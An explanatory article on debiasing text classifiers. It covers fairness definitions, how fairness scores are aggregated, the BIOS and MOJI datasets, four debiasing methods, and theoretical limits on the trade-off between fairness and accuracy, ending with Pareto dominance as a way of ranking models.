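# Why no single debiasing method wins on both accuracy and fairness, and how model-selection rules change the ranking

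## What do debiasing methods do, and how are accuracy and fairness measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might use a loan application to predict whether the applicant will repay or default, or a biography to predict the person's profession. Engineers usually train classifiers to make as few errors as possible on average, but a low average can hide large differences between demographic groups. A classifier may fail to identify qualified women far more often than qualified men. Debiasing methods reduce such differences by changing the classifier's data, its training or its outputs. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a software library with 14 of these methods. Someone who has applied several of them to the same task must then decide which is best.

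Comparisons normally also include an ordinary classifier, trained only to minimise average error. Papers call it "standard", "vanilla" or ERM (empirical risk minimisation).

Even two ordinary models can be hard to rank. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compares two snapshots of one classifier, taken after five and nine passes over the training data. For each profession, it reports the hit rate, the share of members labelled correctly, split by gender and by whether the person's home country is wealthy. The snapshots barely differ on professors. On paralegals, the earlier snapshot treats the four groups more evenly but has a lower hit rate for every group. On DJs, the earlier snapshot is uneven by both gender and wealth, and the later one mainly by gender, but the earlier one has the higher hit rate overall. Deciding which snapshot is fairer requires a definition of fairness and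 a way to reduce a table of rates to one number.

### Three definitions of group fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic of a classifier's decisions to be equal across groups. Three versions are common. In the formulas below, $A$ is the applicant's group, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 if the bank lends).

- *Demographic parity*: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$. If the bank lends to 30% of the men who apply, it lends to 30% of the women.
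- *Equal opportunity*: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$. If 80% of the men who would repay get a loan, so do 80% of the women who would repay.
- *Equalized odds*: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for both $y=1$ and $y=0$. On top of equal opportunity, if 10% of the men who would default get a loan anyway, so do 10% of the women who would default.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they found two flaws in demographic parity. A bank can satisfy parity by lending to creditworthy men and unqualified women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay. A bank that predicted every outcome correctly would lend to exactly those people,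 and it would fail parity while satisfying equal opportunity and equalized odds.

All three definitions depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and decision, so they cannot distinguish between scenarios in which those statistics are identical. Hardt and colleagues constructed two such scenarios that have different underlying causes and intuitively differ in fairness.

Much of the research on text classifiers uses the true positive rate (TPR) to measure equal opportunity. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) defines the TPR for a gender and an occupation as the share of people in that group whose occupation the classifier predicts correctly. If it labels 90 of 100 female nurses and 7 of 10 male nurses as nurses, the TPRs are 90% for women and 70% for men. Researchers compute TPRs for every profession because, with many professions, there is no single "advantaged"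 outcome like getting a loan.

### From a table of rates to one fairness score

The result is a table with a row for each class and a column for each group. Here is an invented one, with two professions and four groups.

| Profession | Women, wealthy country | Women, elsewhere | Men, wealthy country | Men, elsewhere | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
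| Surgeon | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

*Fair Enough*, by Han and colleagues, describes how to reduce the TPR gaps to one number in two rounds of aggregation. Each gap is the absolute difference between a group's TPR and the class average. For nurses the gaps are 5, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points; for surgeons all four are 10. The first round aggregates over groups within each class, and taking the mean gives 7.5 points for nurses and 10 for surgeons. The second round aggregates over classes. Many papers use the quadratic mean here, which gives extra weight to the classes with the largest gaps: $\sqrt{(7.5^2 + 10^2)/2} \approx 8.8$ points. Subtracting this from 100% gives a fairness score of 91.2%, where higher is fairer.

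Such a score depends heavily on how the gaps are combined. The experiments in *Fair Enough* sum the gaps over groups instead of averaging them, so with four groups the combined gap is four times as large, and the same table would score 64.6%. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses two groups and subtracts one TPR from the other. The size of that difference equals the sum of the two TPRs' distances from their midpoint, which is twice the mean distance. These choices don't change which of two models is fairer on the same data, but they make fairness scores from different papers unsafe to compare.

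Other choices do change the order. Most of the aggregation formulas in use are cases of the generalised mean. It raises each of the values $a_1$ to $a_n$ to a power $p$, averages the results and undoes the power at the end:

$$\text{generalised mean} = \left(\frac{a_1^p + a_2^p + \cdots + a_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary average, and $p=2$ gives the quadratic mean. As $p$ grows, the largest values get more weight. The result is the maximum at $p=+\infty$ and the minimum at $p=-\infty$.

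Suppose the two rows of gaps above come from two models for the same profession. Model A has gaps of 5, 5, 5 and 15 points, and model B has four gaps of 10. Model A is fairer by the mean gap (7.5 against 10), but model B is fairer by the maximum gap (10 against 15). The quadratic mean still favours A (8.7 against 10), and B becomes fairer once $p$ exceeds about 3.2. Both answers are valid. The mean gives every group equal weight, while the maximum depends only on the group furthest from the average, so someone has to decide which matters for the task.

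The size of a fairness gap also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. TPRs of 10% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points, as do TPRs of 80% and 90%, but the ratio is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.89 for the second. Only the second pair would pass an "80% rule", which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

A gap also doesn't measure how good the rates are. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups identically, so papers report performance alongside fairness. Performance usually means accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right. One debiased model in *Fair Enough* reached 100.0% fairness on the data used for reporting, but its accuracy was 29.8%. Labeling everyone a professor would have given about the same accuracy, since professors make up 29.9% of the paper's training biographies.

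### Two datasets: BIOS and MOJI

Two text datasets recur in this literature. For the first, BIOS, De-Arteaga and colleagues extracted 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the occupation (e.g. "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. The 28 occupations range in size from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), and pronouns determine each biography's binary gender label.

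When the researchers deleted first names and words like "she" and "his", the TPR gaps shrank but did not vanish, and they still correlated with the share of women in each occupation. For the simplest text representation, that correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

Later researchers had to scrape the web again and got slightly different collections. One variant adds a label for the wealth of the person's home country, which creates the four groups above, but only about 30% of the biographies have both labels. Two-group and four-group results on "BIOS" therefore come from rather different data.

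MOJI is a sentiment task on tweets. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built it from tweets containing positive or negative emoji. They deleted the emoji and used their sentiment as the label to predict. The tweets are grouped by dialect, African-American English or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. The dialect labels are an earlier model's estimates, based on the tweet author's location and wording.

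MOJI's training data are deliberately biased. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) uses a training mix of 40% happy African-American English tweets, 10% happy Standard American English, 10% sad African-American English and 40% sad Standard American English, so dialect alone predicts the mood correctly for 80% of the tweets. The test data contain all four combinations in equal numbers, which reduces the accuracy of predicting mood from dialect to 50%.

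In the *FairLib* experiments the ordinary model reached 72.3% accuracy and 61.2% fairness on MOJI, against 82.3% and 85.1% on two-group BIOS.

### How four debiasing methods work

Researchers group debiasing methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing adjusts a trained model. Nearly every method has a trade-off setting, a number that controls how much performance is given up for fairness. In an earlier version of the *FairLib* paper (2022), Han, Shen and colleagues note that setting this number to zero in their software produces the ordinary model, without debiasing.

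**Balancing the training data.** Of MOJI's 100,000 training tweets, 40,000 are happy and in African-American English, while 10,000 are happy and in Standard American English. Down-sampling randomly deletes tweets from the larger combinations of mood and dialect until each combination has 10,000, leaving 40,000 in total. Reweighting keeps every tweet but changes how much it counts in the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. Each tweet's weight is the number of tweets with its mood, divided by the number of dialects times the number of tweets with both its mood and dialect. A happy tweet therefore gets a weight of $50{,}000/(2 \times 40{,}000) = 0.625$ if it is in African-American English and $50{,}000/(2 \times 10{,}000) = 2.5$ if it is in Standard American English. These weights make the two dialects contribute equally within each mood.

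Training data can be balanced in different ways, and *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compares three of them on BIOS, which has 257,000 training biographies. Cutting the data to equal numbers of men and women overall left 237,000 biographies and changed the results very little, since the genders were already nearly balanced. Equalising the numbers within each profession left 37,000 biographies and reduced the TPR gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. Making all 56 combinations of profession and gender the same size left only 5,000, because every combination had to be cut to the size of the rarest. Accuracy dropped to 66.1%, and the TPR gap was 10.9 points, no better than with balancing within each profession.

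The trade-off setting here is how far to move from the original mix towards the balanced one, which on MOJI means somewhere between 80/20 and 50/50. A classifier trained on balanced data can still be biased, and moving past the balanced point may help. In a preliminary experiment, Han and colleagues reweighted MOJI to 40/60, and the gap fell from 21.5 points at 50/50 to 11.3, with slightly higher accuracy.

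**Adversarial training.** Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, developed the version that later papers label ADV. A neural text classifier has an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers (a vector), and a final part that predicts the class from that vector. Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which predicts the person's group from the same vector. Training then alternates between opposing adjustments. The adversary changes so as to predict the group better. The encoder changes so that the class stays easy to predict and the group becomes hard to predict. For the classifier, the quantity to minimise is

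$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda \, L_{\text{group}},$$

the main loss minus $\lambda$ times the adversary's loss. In practice a "gradient reversal" step does the work: it multiplies the adversary's correction signal by $-\lambda$ before passing it back to the encoder.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off, but results do not change smoothly as it increases. On MOJI, Han and colleagues saw the gaps shrink and accuracy rise as $\lambda$ went from 0.01 to about 1, but above roughly 16 the model became more biased again. Elazar and Goldberg found training so unstable with $\lambda$ above 5 that accuracy on the main task never rose past 50%. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the technique "hard to get right and often touchy".

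Even when the adversary can no longer predict the protected attribute, the vectors may still encode it. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, about chance for a two-way guess. A new network of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, predicted the author's race label with 56.0% accuracy. Han and colleagues responded with DADV, which uses several adversaries and adds a penalty that encourages them to use different features of the vector.

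**Iterative null-space projection (INLP).** Ravfogel and colleagues leave the encoder alone and edit its vectors afterwards. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train an ordinary model and take the vectors that enter its last layer.
2. Train a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to predict the group from those vectors.
3. Remove from every vector $x$ its component along $w$: $x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$.
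4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the edited vectors for a chosen number of rounds.
5. Retrain the last layer on the result.

With $w=(1,1)$ and $x=(3,1)$, step 3 gives $x'=(1,-1)$, and $w \cdot x' = 0$. The product is also 0 for every other vector after step 3, so this linear classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Another linear classifier often still can, so the method repeats the steps. Because equal opportunity concerns people within the same class, the researchers trained the group classifier in each round of their fairness experiments on examples from one randomly chosen profession or sentiment class.

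The number of rounds controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Each round removes a direction that may also carry information about the profession. With vectors from the language model BERT and 300 rounds, the gap on BIOS fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With plain word counts as input, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after INLP, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a non-linear variant for that reason. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection removes a comparable amount of linear information while changing the rest of the space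 less.

**Group-specific thresholds.** Many classifiers output a score, and the bank lends if the score exceeds a threshold. Hardt and colleagues keep the scores but give each group its own threshold. For example, suppose five men who would repay have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and five women who would repay have scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A common threshold of 0.55 accepts four of the men and two of the women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.35 accepts four of each, which satisfies equal opportunity, but it also accepts more women who would default. The full procedure therefore considers every possible common TPR, finds the pair of thresholds that produces it, and keeps the pair with the lowest total loss from errors.

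Equalized odds is harder to reach because the same two thresholds, one per group, must also give both groups the same rate of loans to defaulters. Often no pair of thresholds does this, so the lender can instead give a group two thresholds and decide at random for applicants who score between them.

The trade-off setting is the difference in TPR that the engineer will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20 points, the women's threshold could stay at 0.45, which accepts three of the five. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) treats such thresholds as optimal when there are two classes, the group is known, and the scores are the true probabilities. The method needs the applicant's group at decision time, whereas the other three need it only during training.

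### Training, validation and test sets

A single method therefore produces many models, which differ in their trade-off setting, their random starting point, and when they were saved during training. To compare methods, researchers either summarize all of each method's models or pick one using a selection rule, such as "take the most accurate".

Researchers split the data into three sets. They fit models on the training set, compare them and pick one on the validation set (also called the development set), and use the test set only at the end, to compute the results they publish. Without this separation, the results would make the method look better than it is. Among fifty models, the one that scores best on a given set of people does so partly by luck, and that advantage does not carry over to other people.

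Chance affects fairness scores more than accuracy scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues reserved 10% of BIOS for validation and 25% for testing, because both sets need enough people of each gender in every occupation. With four groups, even these sets can have too few people per group in some occupations. The training set in *Fair Enough* has 221 rappers, and only about 1% of them, roughly two people, are women from outside the wealthy countries. The validation set is less than a sixth as large. When a group has only one person in an occupation, its TPR there is either 0% or 100%, and the fairness score gives rappers the same weight as professors.

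One INLP model in that study had similar accuracy on the validation set (80.3%) and the test set (81.4%), but its fairness was 54.4% on the validation set and 62.4% on the test set. All the models the study selected looked less fair on the validation set than on the larger test set. Small samples tend to lower measured fairness because chance differences between groups usually widen an absolute gap.

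## Why does making a classifier fairer often cost accuracy, and when does it cost nothing?

Debiasing can reduce accuracy for two reasons. The definition of fairness may rule out the most accurate decisions, in which case every method loses accuracy. Or a method may fail to find the most accurate decisions that the definition allows, in which case a better method would lose less. Experiments usually measure the two losses together, but in simple cases arithmetic is enough to calculate the first.

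### Demographic parity when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B would repay it. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people, but it fails demographic parity because it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

If the bank lends to 60% of both groups, it has to approve 30 people in group B who will default. If it lends to 30% of both, it has to refuse 30 people in group A who would repay. At 45%, it makes 15 mistakes of each kind. Any common rate between 30% and 60% leads to at least 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, and rates outside that range lead to more, so accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

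Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity,

$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \ge |\text{base rate}_A - \text{base rate}_B|,$$

where each error is the share of that group's members the classifier gets wrong. The proof is short. The share of a group that the classifier labels positive can differ from the base rate only because of mistakes, so the difference is at most the group's error. Parity forces both groups to the same positive rate, so the two errors together must cover the whole distance between the base rates. At least one group therefore has an error of at least half that distance, here 15%. The bound holds for every algorithm, and the loan example attains it. Partial parity costs less: if the bank tolerates a 10-point difference in lending rates, the errors need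 to cover only 20 points, and accuracy can reach 90%.

The bound does not depend on group sizes, but overall accuracy does, which can make the cost look smaller than it is. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, a bank with perfect foresight can lend to 60% of each group and still be right 97% of the time, but all of its mistakes are in group B, where 30% of the decisions are wrong.

The make-up of a dataset matters just as much. On MOJI's skewed training data, where the base rates of the two dialects are 80% and 20%, even a perfect classifier would fall to 70% accuracy under demographic parity. On the balanced test data, parity need not lower its accuracy at all.

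Equal opportunity, by contrast, does not require a perfect predictor to lose any accuracy. Neither does accuracy parity, an alternative discussed in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which requires equal error rates in all groups.

### Equal opportunity when one group is harder to predict

Real classifiers make mistakes, often more about one group than another. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the bank can use its data to sort each group into two bins of 50. In group A, people in the upper bin have a 90% chance of repaying and people in the lower bin have a 10% chance. In group B, the chances are 60% and 40%. Each group contains 50 people who would repay, but the bank can identify them much more accurately in group A.

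The most accurate rule is to lend to everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means the upper bin of both groups. The bank is right about 90 people in group A and 60 in group B, or 75% overall. It reaches 45 of the 50 repayers in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B, so the TPRs are 90% and 60%. (The rule satisfies demographic parity, because it accepts half of each group. For these applicants parity is free and equal opportunity is not.)

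There are two simple ways to close the gap.

- *Raise B's TPR to 90%.* The bank needs 15 more repayers from group B, and only the lower bin is left. Since 40% of that bin repay, it has to accept 37.5 people at random, on average, of whom 22.5 will default. It gains 15 correct decisions and loses 22.5. Accuracy falls to 71.25%.
- *Lower A's TPR to 60%.* The bank turns away a third of A's upper bin, about 16.7 people. Fifteen of them would have repaid. Accuracy falls to about 68.3%.

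| Rule | TPR in A | TPR in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Raise B's TPR | 90% | 90% | 90% | 52.5% | 71.25% |
| Lower A's TPR | 60% | 60% | 76.7% | 60% | 68.3% |
| Lend to everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a graph shows fairness (100% minus the difference between the TPRs) on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The most accurate rule sits at 70% fairness and 75% accuracy. From there, the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot gain on one score without losing on the other, runs in a straight line down to 100% fairness and 71.25% accuracy. Halfway along, B's TPR is 75% and accuracy is about 73.1%. Lowering A's TPR instead gives a second line from the same starting point, which falls almost twice as fast and ends at 68.3% accuracy. Every rule on the second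 line except the first is less accurate than the equally fair rule on the frontier. Lending to everyone is also perfectly fair by this measure, but it sits far below both lines.

The second line is an example of *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain for the other group. Fifteen creditworthy people in group A lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. The fairness score is still 100%, the same as when the bank raises B's TPR. Whether levelling down is ever acceptable is an ethical question that can't be decided from the score.

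Raising B's TPR also lowers accuracy. More of B's repayers get loans, but so do more of its defaulters, and accuracy within group B drops from 60% to 52.5%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applies a "no-harm" test, under which no group's error may exceed its error under the ordinary model. Both fair rules with equal TPRs fail this test, one because it raises error in group A and the other because it raises error in group B. No fairer rule could pass, because the starting rule already has the lowest possible error in each group.

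Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) explain this kind of accuracy loss in general terms in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They use Chernoff information to measure how separable a group is, meaning how well the best possible classifier could tell its positive members from its negative ones. They approximate error rates with the Chernoff exponent and consider groups in which both classes are equally common. They prove that if two such groups are equally separable, the most accurate classifiers already satisfy equal opportunity. If one group is less separable, equal opportunity requires a classifier for at least one group that is less accurate than the best one for that group.

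Their numerical example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, negative members average 0 and positive members average 4. In the unprivileged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the classes overlap more. The best cutoffs are halfway between the averages, at 2 and 2.5, which give true positive rates of 97.7% and 93.3%. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy is 95.5%.

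Dutta and colleagues analyse two repairs. One leaves the privileged group alone and lowers the other group's cutoff to 2, which reduces overall accuracy to 94.3% in the example. The other raises the privileged group's cutoff to 2.5, which reduces accuracy to 94.8%. Levelling down therefore loses less accuracy here, the reverse of the loan example. Moving both groups to a cutoff of about 2.32 loses the least, leaving accuracy at 95.1%. A method that simply maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint may thus do some levelling down.

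### The best achievable frontier

In both examples, the best fair rule used a separate threshold for each group. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that this is true much more widely. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions with any sensible utilities for the decision maker and any single fairness score that depends on each group's average benefit. Every rule on the frontier then applies a group-specific threshold to a person's success probability (the chance that someone with those features belongs to the positive class).

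The core of the proof is an exchange argument. If a rule does not use a threshold in some group, shifting its approvals between people in that group with different success probabilities can raise the decision maker's utility without changing the group's average benefit. The fairness score depends only on the groups' average benefits, so it stays the same, and the original rule cannot have been on the frontier.

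The frontier's position therefore depends on the distribution of success probabilities in each group, the decision maker's utilities and the fairness score. It is the same whether an engineer changes the data, the training or the outputs, and no method that uses the same features can get past it.

For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the thresholds are minimums that people have to reach. With other scores, they can be maximums. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't, with fairness defined as equal average benefit. In their synthetic population, most of the frontier consists of rules that treat the members of one group who are *least* likely to be ill. This is an extreme form of levelling down, and it shows that a rule on the frontier is not necessarily defensible, because these rules reduce the better-off group's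 average benefit by treating the wrong patients.

The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not extend to equalized odds, which constrains two rates. It also covers only two-way decisions, whereas BIOS has 28 professions.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use explicit formulas for the thresholds. For demographic parity with two groups they are

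$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2\pi_1}, \qquad t_0 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s}{2\pi_0},$$

and for equal opportunity

$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2 - s/q_1}, \qquad t_0 = \frac{1}{2 + s/q_0}.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the groups' shares of the population, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of the population who are in each group and positive, and $s$ sets how fair the rule must be. At $s=0$ the threshold is one half for everyone. As $s$ moves away from zero, one group's threshold rises and the other's falls. In the demographic parity formula, the smaller group's threshold moves further because changing decisions in that group affects fewer people.

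In the exam example, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both a quarter, and equal TPRs require $s \approx 0.18$. The thresholds are then about 78% for the privileged group and 37% for the other. These correspond to the common exam cutoff of 2.32, since the same score is weaker evidence of a positive outcome in the less separable group. The large difference in thresholds costs only 0.4 points of accuracy. People close to the original threshold had about an even chance of being positive, so changing their decisions costs almost nothing, and the price rises only as the thresholds move further apart. (The loan example had a straight frontier because everyone in B's lower bin had the same 40% chance.)

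Sharma and colleagues estimated the frontier from "soft labels", the probability that each person or image belongs to the positive class. They used synthetic data, a set of images and the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Three of the four existing methods they tested made more errors than the estimated limit at the same level of fairness. The fourth, MIFPO, often appeared to beat the limit, which they attribute to MIFPO computing a different, more optimistic bound. Many of the methods fell short of the limit even when they weren't required to be fair, so part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from fairness came from worse training.

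Wilms and Heitz saw the same on Adult. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds, one for each group, and compared the results with PF-SMG, an earlier method that adjusts the training. For every PF-SMG model, some pair of thresholds did better. PF-SMG was less accurate even at the point where fairness didn't matter and both groups should face the same threshold, so the fact that it doesn't use a person's group when making a decision doesn't fully explain the difference. Its decisions there changed gradually around the threshold when they should have switched sharply. The comparison somewhat overstates the thresholds' advantage, because the researchers picked the best pairs on the test set. With 40,222 people and only two numbers to choose, the effect is probably small.

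### When the cost vanishes or reverses

The frontier is a limit for one set of labels and features. Changing either can remove the trade-off or turn it around.

Making a classifier fairer can lower its measured accuracy when the labels in the data are biased against a group, because accuracy is agreement with those labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) gives the example of American lenders who refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that corrects such a label is scored as less accurate. Cooper and Abrams argue that researchers who use such data end up trading fairness off against past unfairness.

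*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) checks this with real data, using a dataset of 856 school students that has two sets of labels, one for how people predicted each student would do and one for how the student actually did. The study trained models on the predictions. The fairer models were less accurate when tested against the same kind of prediction, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the predictions, which are the more biased labels, did worse on the actual results, so the choice of test labels can reverse a comparison between methods. This is one small dataset, and datasets with two sets of labels are rare.

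MOJI is similar, although its problem is a skewed sample rather than wrong labels. Its test set is balanced, so a method that stops the classifier from relying on dialect can improve both accuracy and fairness, as adversarial training did up to a point.

Dutta and colleagues further prove that whenever equal opportunity reduces accuracy in their setting, one can construct "ideal" data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the exam example, the unprivileged group's negative members would average 0 instead of 1, matching the privileged group's average. Several different datasets may qualify as ideal, and the theorem doesn't show that any of them describes the world better than the data at hand. That would take separate evidence, such as the students' actual results.

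If making a classifier fairer lowers its accuracy because one group is hard to predict, more informative features for that group should reduce the loss. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group's outcomes easier to separate exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second test for the unprivileged group, with averages of 1 and 2, raises that group's best accuracy from 93.3% to about 94.3%. The privileged group's best accuracy is still 97.7%, so the trade-off shrinks but remains.

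Large gains are possible when the existing model uses little information. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies American property tax, where officials estimate each home's value to set its tax. With little data, their estimates drift towards the local average. They overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. Fairness here means assessing cheap and expensive homes at the same proportion of their sale price, so perfectly accurate estimates would be perfectly fair.

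Smith and colleagues first compared a model that used three property characteristics with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added Census data about the neighbourhood to models built on the official assessments. This time 238 of 1,619 counties changed significantly, and 229 of those improved on both measures. They caution that these models start well below the frontier, and that a trade-off may appear once assessments get close to it.

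More accurate property valuations don't always make a property tax fairer, because the effect depends on whose errors are corrected. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals like these mostly lower valuations that officials had set too high on expensive homes, which raises average accuracy but makes the tax less fair.

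Cooper and Abrams object to collecting more data on disadvantaged groups as a remedy, since many of these groups in the United States already face more surveillance than others. Dutta and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a job applicant usually wants the chance to give more information at an interview, and that an institution can ask everyone for the extra features. This answer is reasonable for an interview or a medical examination, but it is less convincing when disclosure itself carries a risk, as it can for transgender people, because asking everyone the same question then puts some people at greater risk than others.

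Cooper and Abrams also criticise researchers who admit the data are biased but then treat the labels as true, citing Dutta and colleagues as an example. The criticism is partly fair, because Dutta and colleagues do assume correct labels and attribute the bias to the features. But they too conclude that accuracy on biased data is a poor measure of performance. A third objection, which applies to all the calculations in this section, is that equal rates may not be what fairness requires, for instance when a policy is meant to make up for past exclusion.

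A model can become fairer without losing accuracy if it was poorly tuned to begin with. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) and its step size affected both the accuracy and the fairness of ordinary models. A badly tuned ordinary model lies below the accuracy-fairness frontier, so better training can raise both scores, as data augmentation often did in their benchmark. If a debiased model beats such a baseline on both, the improvement may have nothing to do with the part of the method that targets fairness.

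### Why methods reach different points

Debiasing methods differ in how they trade accuracy against fairness. They also differ in how close they come to the best achievable tradeoff, partly because they address different causes of disparity.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares two such causes. Changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative reduced fairness much more than removing members of that group from the training data. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines earlier experiments by Wick and colleagues and finds that reweighting corrects for a skewed sample but not for wrong labels. This makes sense, because a wrong label stays wrong whatever its weight. MOJI's bias is a skewed sample, which reweighting can fix, so a good result on MOJI is weak evidence about data with biased labels.

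The loss of accuracy can also depend on which feature the bias affects. In the synthetic data of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy only slightly when historical bias affected one feature and considerably when it affected another.

Methods also optimise stand-ins for the score that researchers report. If standard adversarial training succeeds completely, decisions no longer depend on the group, which is demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon's bound applies. When base rates differ, this is a stricter requirement than equal opportunity, which TPR gaps measure, so the method can lose accuracy by meeting a requirement that the reported score doesn't impose. INLP's fairness experiments partly avoid this mismatch by working within one class at a time.

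Some methods target yes-or-no decisions and others target the underlying scores. Defrance and colleagues tested a threshold method, Error Parity, on a task about public health insurance. It could reduce the difference in decisions between two groups while keeping the ordinary model's accuracy of 78.8%. But its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 69.5%, against 81.2% for the ordinary model. A method that worked on the scores directly had no loss in AUROC.

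Penalising unfairness can also produce inefficient models, meaning that one group's loss could be lower without raising the other's. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained employment classifiers with a gradually stronger penalty and plotted the loss for men against the loss for women. The models moved well away from the frontier, the set of best achievable combinations. This frontier compares the two groups' performance, whereas the one in the loan example compares accuracy with fairness, so a model can be on one and off the other. The rule that raises B's TPR to 90% is the most accurate way to equalise the TPRs, but it is still inefficient in this sense because the bank could go back to 60% accuracy in group B without affecting anyone in group A.

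## When can two debiased models not be ranked?

Two debiased models can't be ranked by their accuracy and fairness scores alone when one is more accurate and the other is fairer. If one model is both more accurate and fairer, it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about those two scores.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $f$ its fairness score, where higher is better for both. Model 1 *dominates* model 2 if

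$$a_1 \ge a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad f_1 \ge f_2,$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. Two models with different scores are *incomparable* if neither dominates the other. The *Pareto frontier* of a set of models contains every model that no other model in the set dominates. In the loan example the set was all possible decision rules. Here it is a list of trained models, all of which may fall well short of the best achievable frontier.

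In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2024) illustrate these terms with a buyer who wants a cheap, fast car. A BMW that costs €50,000 and reaches 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln that costs €60,000 and reaches 130 km/h. A Beetle that costs €3,000 and reaches 120 km/h is incomparable with both.

Dominance is a *partial order*, which means it ranks some pairs of models but not others. Accuracy alone ranks every pair except ties, so any list has a most accurate model or a tie for first. With two scores, the frontier of a list always contains at least one model, but it may contain several with different scores. In that case, no model is best until someone decides how much accuracy to give up for a gain in fairness.

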